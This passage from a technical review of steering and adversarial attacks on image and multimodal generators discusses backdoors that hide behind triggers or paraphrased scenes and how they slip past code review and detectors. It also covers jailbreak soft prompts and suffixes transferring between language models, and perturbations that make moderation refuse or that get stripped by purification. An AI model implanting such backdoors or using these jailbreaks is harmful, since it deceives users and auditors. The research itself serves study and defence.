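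The 3 looks like a real effect, because both concept examples have a higher first coordinate than both neutral ones. The −1 comes entirely from the neutral example (1, 3), without which $v$ would be (3, 0). Perhaps that example was a sentence about the sea, and the second coordinate represents water. Steering with $v$ would then add the concept but also weaken the representation of water. A higher strength amplifies both changes. At $\alpha = 4$, the first coordinate rises by 12 and the second falls by 4.

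Matched pairs reduce such accidents. If the second concept example had also been about the sea, its state might have been (5, 3) instead of (5, 1). The two differences would then be (2, 0) and (4, 0), and their average, (3, 0), would have no water component. But matching can't remove something that differs in the same way in every pair, such as the extra "and" in the sentence pairs that Zhuang and colleagues used to select embedding entries.

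More examples also help, since the random part of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. One can check how much of it remains by splitting the pairs into two random halves, computing a vector from each, and measuring the cosine similarity $\rho$ between them. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the vector from all the pairs has a cosine similarity to the true direction of about

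$$\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

A $\rho$ of 0.91 gives 0.98, and a $\rho$ of 0.45 gives 0.79. However, a flaw shared by every pair appears in both halves, so a vector can pass this check and still point partly in the wrong direction.

The direct evidence on sample size comes from language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the vector from all 500 pairs in a dataset with vectors from random subsets of those pairs. The similarity generally rises with the size of the subset, but much faster for some datasets than for others. It has to approach 1 as the subsets grow, because they come from the same 500 pairs. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that vectors from few examples work best at low strengths, while those from more examples keep improving at higher strengths. The raw difference between the two groups gets smaller as the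 sample grows, even though steering improves. One would expect this if part of the difference in a small sample is noise, so a longer vector isn't necessarily better.

### The same vector in text and in images

In language models, people usually compute steering vectors from pairs of sentences. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested whether a vector computed from sentences also steers pictures, and the other way round. They used UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). Unlike diffusion models, these generate text tokens and image tokens one after another with the same weights, so the same vector can be added to either kind of token.

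The study used 100 matched text pairs and 100 matched image pairs for each of eight concepts. A text pair was two sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and the researchers took the hidden state at the last word of each. For an image pair, they generated a picture and had an image editor make two versions of it, for example one where the person looks happy and one where the person looks sad. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in each version. For each layer, they averaged the 100 differences between paired hidden states and scaled the result to length one.

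They steered the models by adding the vector to every generated token in four consecutive layers, or eight in Emu3.5, which has about twice as many layers. In text generation, they also added it to the words in the prompt that named the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash compared each steered output with an unsteered one, both unlabeled, and chose the one that showed more of the concept. Its agreement with human raters was moderate to good (Cohen's κ = 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

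The main measure, recovery, is the success of a transferred vector divided by the success of a vector computed in the same medium as the output. Success is averaged over a range of steering strengths. The table shows UniAR's results at its middle layers and the cosine similarity between each concept's text and image vectors.

| Concept | Recovery, text vector on images | Recovery, image vector on text | Cosine similarity |
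| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Age | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Cleanness | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Chaos | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Near or far | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Left or right | 0.07 | – | −0.02 |
| Colour | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Average recovery was 0.84 for images and 0.74 for text. The text average leaves out the left/right concept because even the text vector barely steered text on it. Without that concept, the image average would be 0.95.

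On Emu3.5 and Liquid, the text vectors steered pictures better than the image vectors, with average recoveries of 1.10 and 1.20. Zeng and colleagues think this is mostly because the image vectors were weak. At the middle layers, the image vectors had success scores of only 0.44 and 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. The image vectors for emotion were also unstable in these two models. They and the vectors for left and right had split-half similarities between 0.45 and 0.84, while every other vector in the study reached at least 0.91.

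Vectors that transfer well tend to be more similar, but the correlation is modest (0.38 across the three models), and the table has clear exceptions. The two near–far vectors work nearly equally well even though they are almost perpendicular. The colour vectors are the most similar, but the image vector recovers less than half of the effect on text. A model evidently responds to more than one direction for the same concept, so comparing a suspicious vector with a known one would be a poor way to find out what the suspicious vector does.

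A vector can also change things that don't appear in the pairs it was made from. A vector made from formal and colloquial sentences produced images with people in suits and neatly stacked laundry. One made from English sentences and their French translations gave houses mansard roofs and made people look more feminine. In the other direction, from images to text, a vector for low image resolution made text shorter and vaguer. One description had 36 words, compared with 65 from the unsteered model.

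An earlier study by Wang and Li found transfer from text to images but not from images to text. They mainly used BAGEL, which has separate weights for generating text and images, and they tested answers to questions instead of free writing. The two-way result may depend on the shared weights, and it is weak evidence about diffusion models, where the text encoder and the denoiser are separate networks.

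### Choosing the layer and the strength

The best layers depend on the model and the direction of transfer. In all three models Zeng and colleagues tested, text vectors worked best on images at the middle layers. Image vectors worked best on text at early layers in UniAR and at late layers in the other two models.

Diffusion transformers offer still more choices of where and when to steer, because they have separate text and image streams and run many times per picture. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) chooses a block in one such model by measuring how much each block changes the image stream, and by copying activations between runs to see which blocks' activations affect the output. Both tests pointed to block 18, the last block with separate text and image weights. The method adds the vector at that block and every later one, rescaled to the typical size of each block's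 activations. *SHIFT* (2026) instead steers the text stream of Flux models, with a separate vector for each text token.

The same steering strength can have very different effects in different models. Although Zeng and colleagues scaled every vector to length one, pictures began to break down near a strength of 10 in UniAR and near 0.5 in Liquid. Below that point, the damage to pictures was fairly mild. At 60% of the tested range, the effect exceeded 90% of its maximum, and the pictures were still about 90% as coherent as unsteered ones. Text was more fragile, and its fluency fell to about three-quarters by 40% of the range.

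Steering also affects images for prompts unrelated to the target concept. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) steered DMD2, a one-step diffusion model, towards blurriness, and compared prompts about a target concept, such as a banana, with unrelated ones. As the strength rose, the CLIP score rose by similar amounts for both groups, while a score for the image itself fell equally in both. If someone distributed a model that was always steered, the effect would show in every picture, and users would soon notice.

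### A model that steers itself when it sees a trigger

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, studied what a malicious supplier could do about this. Their altered models add the steering vector only when the prompt contains a trigger that the supplier has chosen:

$$h' = h + T(x)\,\lambda\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

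$T(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is in the prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise, $\lambda$ is the strength, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average hidden states for prompts with and without the concept. The added term is zero without the trigger, so the model behaves like the original. An ordinary benchmark can't reveal the change unless one of its prompts contains the trigger.

For image generation, the researchers altered the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1, with nudity or violence as the added concept. They tested two sets of harmless prompts, 10,481 captions of everyday photographs (COCO) and 463 prompts from an earlier attack (MMA) that had been rewritten to be harmless. They then asked InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, whether each picture contained the concept. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers with the trigger present.

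| Generator | Strength | Nudity, COCO | Violence, COCO | Nudity, MMA | Violence, MMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1 | 19.3 | 27.0 | 68.0 | 78.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1 | 46.9 | 52.4 | 71.9 | 87.5 |
| FLUX-1 | 8 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 95.7 | 99.6 |

Without the trigger, the figures were below 1% on COCO and at most 7.8% on MMA. The attack therefore works on all three generators, though it usually fails on everyday captions with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

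Briglia and colleagues suggest that the two newer generators may be more affected because they also use a T5 text encoder. The comparison with FLUX-1 can't support this, because FLUX-1 was steered at eight times the strength. They also say that FLUX-1's need for a higher strength shows that it is more robust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its text encoders amplify the attack. FLUX-1 may have needed a higher strength simply because they didn't scale their vectors to length one, so the same strength can change the hidden states a lot in one encoder and only a little in another.

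They chose a strength of 8 for FLUX-1 as the smallest that consistently produced the concept with acceptable picture quality. InstructBLIP detected nudity in 18% of the MMA pictures at strength 1, 65% at 2, 94% at 4, 96% at 8 and 97% at 15. Since 4 did almost as well as 8, the choice must have depended partly on how the pictures looked.

For both versions of Stable Diffusion, they chose a strength of 1 because higher values increasingly degraded the picture and eventually its meaning. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the detection rate for violence rose from about 77% at strength 1 to 100% at 2 and 4, then fell to 51% at 8, presumably because many pictures no longer showed anything recognisable. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rate stayed near 99% up to strength 15, so InstructBLIP's answers alone would not reveal the damage.

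Reading the code is a weak safeguard against backdoors. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners reviewed clean and altered versions of two model files, and none raised a security concern. After being warned that a backdoor might be present, one of them found it in one of the files. The sample is small and neither file belonged to an image generator, but the task was easier than a real audit, where reviewers would have to find the relevant files themselves.

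Briglia and colleagues then built a detector that monitors the model while it runs. It measures how similar the hidden states of neighbouring layers are, learns the normal pattern from clean inputs, and flags inputs that depart from it. On an image-retrieval model, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On a model that answers questions about pictures, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. They didn't test it on image generation.

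These false-alarm rates would be a problem in practice. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a rate of 9.93% would produce about 990 false alarms for one real one. A follow-up step finds the word that contributed most to each alarm. This was the trigger word in 94.0% of the retrieval cases and 99.8% of the question-answering cases, so a word that recurred across many alarms would be a strong clue to the trigger.

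### A trigger made of meaning

Defenders can search for a fixed trigger. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness with SemBD, a backdoor that responds to a described scene however the user words it. For example, when the scene is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly" activates the backdoor just as well. The model then draws a different scene chosen by the attacker.

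In SemBD, the attacker doesn't add a steering vector but changes the weights that turn text embeddings into keys and values for cross-attention, so that embeddings from one region produce the keys and values of another prompt. Paraphrases trigger the attack because they have similar embeddings, and multiplying similar embeddings by the same matrix gives similar results.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 100 new paraphrases activated the backdoor. It also activated 17.8% of the time when the prompt left out the scene and 14.5% of the time when it left out the action. On Stable Diffusion XL, it activated 37.8% of the time when the prompt left out the subject. Unrelated prompts never activated it. An ordinary user could still set it off by accident with a partly matching prompt, which would be harmful and could expose the backdoor.

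Chen and colleagues tested four detection methods that examine the prompt or the model's response to it:

- NaviT2I measures how much individual tokens change the model's activations in the early denoising steps. A trigger word should stand out.
- UFID makes small changes to the prompt and checks whether the pictures remain suspiciously alike.
- T2IShield looks for abnormal cross-attention patterns, and comes in two versions, FTT and CDA. FTT examines one sample at a time, while CDA compares distributions.

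The table shows how often each method raised an alarm, in percent. The rate for the unmodified model is the false-alarm rate. VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit are earlier backdoors with fixed trigger words.

| Model | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield, FTT | T2IShield, CDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 9.8 | 18.7 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.0 | 85.8 | 96.7 | 68.5 |
| EvilEdit | 22.2 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 |
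| SemBD, several target objects | 12.0 | 20.1 | 25.8 | 2.0 |
| SemBD, one target object | 34.0 | 15.7 | 100 | 98.0 |

Against the usual version of SemBD, where the attacker's scene contains several objects, NaviT2I and UFID did little better than their false-alarm rates. Of T2IShield's two detection methods, FTT did somewhat better, while CDA raised fewer alarms than it did for the unmodified model. But when the attacker's scene had a single main object, T2IShield caught nearly every case. So a trigger based on meaning isn't enough to evade T2IShield, and whether SemBD succeeds depends on what the attacker wants the model to draw. EvilEdit shows that even a fixed trigger word can be fairly hard to detect with these methods.

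None of the four compares the model with a trusted copy, which might work better. On prompts without the trigger, the SemBD model's pictures differed from the unmodified model's by an LPIPS of 0.33. A user with a copy of the original model could therefore run the same prompts through both models with the same random seeds and see that the weights had changed, though not why. Chen and colleagues describe this result as strong preservation of normal behaviour, and the general quality measures support them, with an FID of 23.8 compared with 24.5 before the change.

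Other backdoors besides SemBD also cause unintended changes of this kind. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) reports that backdoors in text encoders also distort concepts close to the attacker's target when the trigger is absent, and that existing defences rarely check for this because they focus on triggers.

Removing SemBD without a trusted copy is difficult. The backdoor still succeeded more than 90% of the time after the model was trained further on clean data. Pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, had little effect up to a ratio of 0.3. At 0.5 it eliminated the backdoor, but FID doubled to 47.5, so the model became much worse at generating other images.

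### Control of the weights or the code

Both backdoors require the attacker to control the model before the victim runs it. SemBD changes the model's weights, and the trigger-dependent steering of Briglia and colleagues changes its code. Someone who can only type prompts or upload pictures can't add $\alpha v$ to a hidden state directly, so they would have to find an input that has the same effect, within the limits of that input.

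The two threats also call for different precautions. Briglia and colleagues' trigger check is part of the program that runs the model, so loading the weights into a trusted copy of the standard program should disable it. This wouldn't help against SemBD, because its altered weights work in any program that loads them. To guard against SemBD, the user needs weights that match the original developer's release, and the developer has to be honest.

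## Using an attack on a model it was not made for

Someone who adds a steering vector controls the model and can compute the vector for it. An image owner usually can't tailor a perturbation this way, because a stranger will choose the editing model. The perturbation therefore has to transfer, which means working on models that the owner didn't use to compute it.

An attack made for one model sometimes transfers to another. Perturbed photographs that fool one image classifier often fool others, and jailbreak texts, which get a language model to answer harmful requests, also carry over between models. But in two studies from 2024, pictures optimised to jailbreak one vision-language model (which takes pictures and text and answers in text) failed on others. To explain the difference, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the input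 can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representation generally can't unless the two models' representations line up geometrically.

### The same outputs in rotated coordinates

Their mathematical argument uses a simple model that turns an input into a representation $\phi(x)$ and reads off one number with fixed weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

We call this model A. Model B gives the same output as model A on every input but stores its representation in different coordinates, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and reads it with $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix such as a rotation.

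Here is an invented example with two coordinates, in which B's representation is A's turned by 90 degrees.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation of a picture | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| Readout weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Output after adding (2, 0) to the representation | 5 | 3 |
| Output after a pixel change that moves A's representation to (5, 2) | 5 | 5 |

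Adding (2, 0) is a very effective attack on A but has no effect on B, which stores the relevant information in its second coordinate. The pixel change affects both equally, because B computes its own coordinates from the altered picture.

For a given length of perturbation, the best internal attack on A points along $w$. The share of its effect that survives on B is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

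where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, $R$ is negative half the time, so the attack is as likely to push B the wrong way as the right way. The average size of $R$ is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size in language models, that is 0.012, and the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is below three in a billion.

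The result for pixel changes follows directly from the assumption that the two models give the same output for every input, since that includes every perturbed input. Separately trained networks don't agree that closely, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. The mathematics gives a good reason to expect internal attacks to fail on another model, but it can't be used to estimate how often input attacks succeed.

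### Classifiers, language models and vision-language models

To test the idea on classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of one network on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The copies differed only in random seed, and each reached about 95% accuracy. They then looked for a single perturbation that would cause 20 pictures from one category to be classified as another. They added it either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers.

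Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies of the network that weren't used to optimise them. Activation perturbations did much worse on those copies, although the ones at layer 1 sometimes transferred. Allowing larger perturbations strengthened the attack on the networks used in the optimisation but didn't improve transfer. Optimising on several networks at once didn't improve transfer either.

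For language models, the internal attack was a soft prompt, a sequence of 80 optimised vectors placed in front of the embedded request. Like the embeddings that CCE learns when it tests concept erasure, these vectors don't have to match any written word. Gupta and colleagues tested eight models in three groups. Models in the same group shared a vector length, so that a soft prompt made for one would fit the others. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model had almost no effect on the rest. However, the optimisation was unstable and success varied a lot between five runs on the same model, which weakens the evidence.

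Gupta and colleagues attacked vision-language models through their text input. They optimised a suffix on two models at a time and tested it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and was often higher on models built from the same language model. In one of the 2024 studies, jailbreak images had hardly transferred at all, even when optimised on eight models. Gupta and colleagues explain the difference by treating text as the real input of these systems. A small network called a projector converts image features into vectors for the language model, so an image's effect on the language model resembles a change to its activations.

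### When internal attacks do transfer

Gupta and colleagues next fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved checkpoints during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models.

They compared the models' representations of the same texts with two measures. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for related models and below 0.05 for independent ones. The other measure, CKA, compares how a whole set of examples is arranged and doesn't change when the coordinates are rotated. It was above 0.99 for related models, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. Models A and B would show this combination of high CKA and low cosine similarity. Cosine similarity therefore seems to be the better guide to whether an internal attack will transfer. But related models also behave alike, so this experiment can't fully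 separate the effect of shared coordinates from that of shared behaviour.

The vision-language evidence for the similarity condition is harder to interpret. The attack transferred when the researchers perturbed a picture's representation after the projector and optimised only through the language model. In their abstract, they attribute this to aligned representations at that point. But when they measured similarity there, they found no pair of models with similar representations, and models that shared a language model became similar only in its last layer.

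### Two meanings of "representation attack"

Gupta and colleagues don't test image generators, and their term "representation-space attack" covers only some of the attacks that use a generator's internal representations. It fits internal changes, which alter the hidden state itself, such as steering vectors, overwritten attention weights and CCE's learned embeddings.

PhotoGuard, VETO and the five-character prompt attack instead change the input. They use a hidden layer to measure progress, but the owner publishes ordinary pixels and the user types ordinary characters. In the rotated example, such an attack transfers perfectly. Suppose an owner uses model A to find a perturbation $\delta$ that gives a photograph the same representation as a grey picture $g$, so that $\phi(x+\delta) = \phi(g)$. Model B then computes

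$$Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = Q^{-1}\phi(g)$$

which is B's own representation of the grey picture. The owner never needed to know B's coordinates.

So the theorem gives no reason to expect PhotoGuard to fail on another editor. If it does fail, the two editors must respond differently to the perturbed picture, which a rotation can't cause. The same is true of the jailbreak pictures that prompted the study, since those were pixel changes too. The theorem applies to them only if one also accepts treating a picture as a change to activations.

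Whether an attack that changes a generator's internal representations works on another generator depends largely on which parts the two models share. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the same CLIP text encoder, so a learned text embedding has the same coordinates in both. It should therefore transfer between them more easily than to a generator with a different text encoder.

### VETO on relatives of FLUX.2

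Grebe and colleagues computed VETO perturbations, which disrupt the attention between source and canvas, on a version of FLUX.2 with weights compressed to 4 bits. They then gave the same protected photographs to four other versions. The table shows edit success in percent on the 300 VetoBench tasks, at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Version of FLUX.2 | Unprotected | VETO |
| --- | --- | --- |
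| 4-bit, used to compute the perturbation | 81.0 | 3.3 |
| Full precision | 76.7 | 6.0 |
| Turbo, distilled to need fewer steps | 76.7 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the style of Berthe Morisot | 66.7 | 1.3 |
| Klein-4B, a smaller model | 70.0 | 4.3 |

The protection held on all of them. This matters because people often run such variants instead of the original release. The full-precision, distilled and style versions share nearly all of their weights with the model Grebe and colleagues attacked, so one would expect the protection to transfer.

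Klein-4B is the more interesting case because it belongs to the same family but isn't a direct descendant. It may use the same image encoder, in which case the perturbation would distort its source latent in the same way. The experiment doesn't test this. It also includes no other attack for comparison, so it can't show whether VETO's objective transfers unusually well.

An owner who knows which editors to expect can avoid relying on transfer. Grebe and colleagues computed one perturbation for both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit by scaling the two gradients to a similar size and averaging them at each update. With 200 updates at 12/255, edit success fell to 1.7% on FLUX.2 and 7.7% on FIBO-Edit. At 8/255, the rates were 1.7% and 20.3%. The shared perturbation is more visible than one needed for FLUX.2 alone. Its LPIPS is 0.26 at 12/255, compared with 0.05 for the usual FLUX.2 perturbation at 4/255.

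### One perturbation for many pictures

An attack can also generalise across pictures. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) compute one perturbation in advance and add it to every picture, so protecting a new photograph takes almost no time. In their tests, PhotoGuard's encoder attack needed more than five minutes per picture on a computer without a graphics card.

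The perturbation is meant to make the editor treat any picture as a picture of something else, such as a tiger. Let $C_\ell(x, c)$ be the output of cross-attention at block $\ell$ of the U-Net for picture $x$ and prompt embedding $c$. The optimisation minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over the training pictures:

$$L_{\text{inject}} = \sum_\ell \big\| C_\ell(x+\delta,\, c_{\text{tiger}}) - C_\ell(x_{\text{tiger}},\, c_{\text{tiger}}) \big\|^2$$

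$$L_{\text{suppress}} = -\sum_\ell \big\| C_\ell(x+\delta,\, c) - C_\ell(x,\, c) \big\|^2$$

The injection loss pulls the internal response to the perturbed picture towards the response to a real target picture, under the target's prompt. The suppression loss pushes it away from the response to the clean picture, under the clean picture's prompt. The attack combines the two kinds of reference used in PhotoGuard and EditShield. Averaging over many pictures forces $\delta$ to work on whatever picture it is added to.

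Lee and colleagues trained the perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 10,000 captioned pictures and a budget of 10/255. A simpler version that used only the injection loss, and scrambled jigsaw pictures instead of real ones, was somewhat weaker.

They then tested transfer to Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and InstructPix2Pix. The table gives the LPIPS between edits of protected and unprotected pictures. A higher value means the attack changed the edit more. PhotoGuard's encoder attack also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 16/255 and a separate perturbation for each picture.

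| Editor | Universal, generated pictures | PhotoGuard, generated pictures | Universal, real photographs | PhotoGuard, real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.606 | 0.584 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.604 | 0.545 | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.660 | 0.634 | 0.646 | 0.661 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.527 | 0.509 | 0.541 | 0.549 |

One fixed perturbation with a smaller budget does about as well as perturbations made for each picture, which is impressive. The claim of strong transfer "across diverse diffusion models" is less convincing because these editors are closely related. InstructPix2Pix started out as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and all four use essentially the same image encoder. PhotoGuard's encoder attack uses only the encoder, so switching editors hardly changes the model it attacks, and it transfers about equally well.

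The scores also have the same weakness as PhotoGuard's original evaluation, because the protection can change an edit without making it fail. Both attacks score higher on Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on the model they were built for, which suggests that Stable Diffusion 2.0's edits simply change more when the input does. The protection is also fairly visible. On real photographs, the LPIPS between the original and the protected picture was 0.38 for the universal perturbation and 0.52 for PhotoGuard.

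Using the same perturbation on every picture creates a further risk, because anyone who obtains it can subtract it from all of them. Lee and colleagues point out that their method can produce many different perturbations, even for the same target, which would reduce this risk if different owners used different ones.

### MIRAGE: getting the service to refuse

Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested whether existing protections work on the commercial services many people use to edit pictures, whose models outsiders cannot inspect. They used FLUX.2 Klein-4B to compute perturbations with PhotoGuard and two methods designed to be more robust or to transfer better, BlurGuard and TDAE. Their encoder version of PhotoGuard moved the image's latent away from the clean latent, as EditShield does, instead of towards a grey target. The perturbations damaged edits on the local FLUX model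 but gave almost no protection on the commercial services.

Moving an attack to an editor that may differ in every part is a much harder test of transfer than switching between versions of FLUX.2 or Stable Diffusion. Pixel perturbations mostly failed this test, so changing the input is evidently not enough for an attack to transfer to such an editor.

MIRAGE targets the service's moderation system rather than the editor itself. This system checks each uploaded picture and blocks editing if the picture appears to break the rules. The owner adds a perturbation to an innocent photograph so that the moderation system classifies it as prohibited content, and the service should then refuse every edit.

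The companies' moderation models are also secret, so Nasery and colleagues use public models as stand-ins. These include eight CLIP-style models, other image encoders and open moderation models such as ShieldGemma. For the encoders, the core objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_i \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{y \in T} \cos\big(F_i(x+\delta),\, F_i(y)\big)$$

where $F_i$ is one of the encoders and $T$ is a set of pictures or texts that represent prohibited content. Sexually explicit targets worked best. Each encoder compares the photograph with the targets in its own coordinates, so rotating those coordinates would change nothing. MIRAGE thus pursues an internal objective through an input change and doesn't need the encoders' representations to line up with one another.

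The optimisation takes 5,000 steps and uses both a shrunken copy of the whole photograph and small crops at full resolution. The crops matter because most encoders accept only small pictures. Combining the two views raised the refusal rate of xAI's Grok from 17% to 75% at 8/255. Adding more stand-in models also helped, with diminishing returns, whereas Gupta and colleagues saw no benefit from optimising on more classifiers.

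The main test used 100 pictures from an editing benchmark and 48 photographs of people, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Nasery and colleagues ran the final experiments on 10 June 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine. An attack succeeded if the service returned a policy message instead of a picture, which is easier to measure than whether an edit looks wrong. MIRAGE succeeded more than 88% of the time on all three, with GPT-Image-2 refusing nearly every request and the other two close to 90%.

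These rates could change without notice if a provider updates its moderation. A photograph that moderation systems mistake for sexual content might also cause its owner trouble, for instance if a social network flags it.

The same kind of transfer can also help the person who wants to edit the picture. Nasery and colleagues simulated an editor who uses four public encoders to perturb the protected photograph again, this time away from the prohibited content. Refusals by Gemini and Grok fell to 12.5%. The attempt only partly succeeded, because the second perturbation damaged the picture and a model judge no longer recognised the person in the edit as the person in the photograph.

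### An editor with no moderation

MIRAGE cannot stop someone who runs an open editor on their own computer without a moderation step. Grebe and colleagues raise this objection, and Nasery and colleagues themselves call local editing the most potent way around their method.

They nevertheless concentrate on commercial services because these produce better edits, which makes them more useful to someone who wants a convincing fake. They also say that methods such as PhotoGuard already work well on open editors, but PhotoGuard's poor results on FLUX.1 Kontext cast doubt on this. VETO would be a better choice for FLUX.2, though it too depends on the owner guessing the right family of editor.

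An owner could try to cover both cases with one perturbation by adding MIRAGE's objective to VETO's. Grebe and colleagues showed that one perturbation can target two editors within a single budget. But MIRAGE alone already uses a budget of 16/255, so a combined perturbation would probably protect less well in at least one case or damage the photograph more visibly.

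## Removing the perturbation: compression, resizing and purification

A perturbation that works against the intended editing model can still fail if someone alters the photograph before editing it. Anyone who downloads the photograph can compress it, shrink it or run it through a program that removes noise. Researchers call deliberate cleaning of this kind purification.

Purification started as a defence for image classifiers, where it often failed because an attacker who knows about the purifier can look for a perturbation that gets past it. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlurGuard* that image protection reverses the order. The owner adds the noise first and can't adapt it to a purifier that someone chooses or invents afterwards. The noise also doesn't help if a clean copy of the photograph is already online.

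Tests of protections differ in how much the person removing the perturbation knows about it. Some use only routine processing, such as the compression a website applies to every upload. Others use general purifiers, which are designed to remove noise without information about how the owner made it. A harder test uses a purifier built against one particular protection. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LightShed (2025), which learns the pattern a known protection adds to images, then subtracts it.

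### Why small perturbations are fragile

JPEG compression damages a perturbation but doesn't reliably erase it. It describes each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Suppose the step for a fine pattern is 20. If the pattern has a strength of 3 in the photograph and the perturbation raises it to 8, both round to 0 and the change disappears. But a rise from 8 to 12 would become a rise from 0 to 20.

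JPEG rounds fine patterns most coarsely, and ordinary protective noise is strongest relative to the photograph in those patterns. A natural photograph's power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, while noise from signed gradient steps is spread much more evenly. If the noise has a ten-thousandth of the photograph's power in the broadest patterns, it has about as much power as the photograph in patterns a hundred times finer. Kim and colleagues measured this excess of fine detail in several protections.

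Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, so changes of +4, −4, +4 and −4 to four neighbouring pixels cancel out, while four changes of +4 still average to +4. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, show that if the noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, dividing the width and height by $s$ leaves $1/s^2$ of its energy, or a sixteenth at $s = 4$. In their test on 2-megapixel photographs, a perturbation computed at full size changed the edit by an LPIPS of 0.157 without shrinking, 0.077 at half the width and 0.044 at a third.

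Diffusion-based purifiers add random noise to the picture and have a diffusion model remove it. The perturbation becomes hard to tell apart from the added noise, and a model trained on ordinary pictures tends to remove both. The model also has to guess at real detail that the noise has hidden, so purification changes clean photographs too.

Kim and colleagues describe an ideal purifier, which would search near the protected picture $\hat x$ for the most probable ordinary picture:

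$$\text{purify}(\hat x) = \arg\max_{\|y-\hat x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \log p(y)$$

The original photograph is always one of the candidates, because the owner changed no pixel value by more than ε. If the protected picture is less probable than the original, this purifier will replace it with a picture at least as probable as the original, though not necessarily the original itself. The owner therefore has a reason to choose a perturbation that keeps the picture probable under a model as well as natural to a person.

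### Six protections before and after purification

Zhao and colleagues tested PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist and three later protections. Of the later three, SDS attacks the denoiser with less computation, DiffusionGuard concentrates on the early denoising steps and varies the inpainting mask, and AdvPaint is designed for inpainting. Zhao's team computed every perturbation on the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 16/255. They used 42 pictures, mostly celebrity portraits, each with 10 instructions and 5 masks, for a total of 2,100 edits.

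They also built two general purifiers. VAE-Trans replaces the editor's image encoder with one trained to map a noisy picture to the latent of the clean one. EditorClean uses a diffusion transformer to reproduce the picture without the noise. They trained both on public pictures with random noise added, and never on protected pictures. The comparison also included JPEG compression and GridPure, an earlier purifier that cleans overlapping patches with a diffusion model.

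The table shows the LPIPS between edits of the protected picture and edits of the clean one on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A higher value means the edit changed more.

| Protection | Not purified | JPEG | GridPure | EditorClean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.176 | 0.416 | 0.258 |
| AdvPaint | 0.581 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.270 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.557 | 0.339 | 0.418 | 0.271 |
| SDS | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.416 | 0.278 |
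| AdvDM | 0.488 | 0.454 | 0.424 | 0.310 |
| Mist | 0.555 | 0.463 | 0.442 | 0.343 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.554 | 0.462 | 0.438 | 0.365 |

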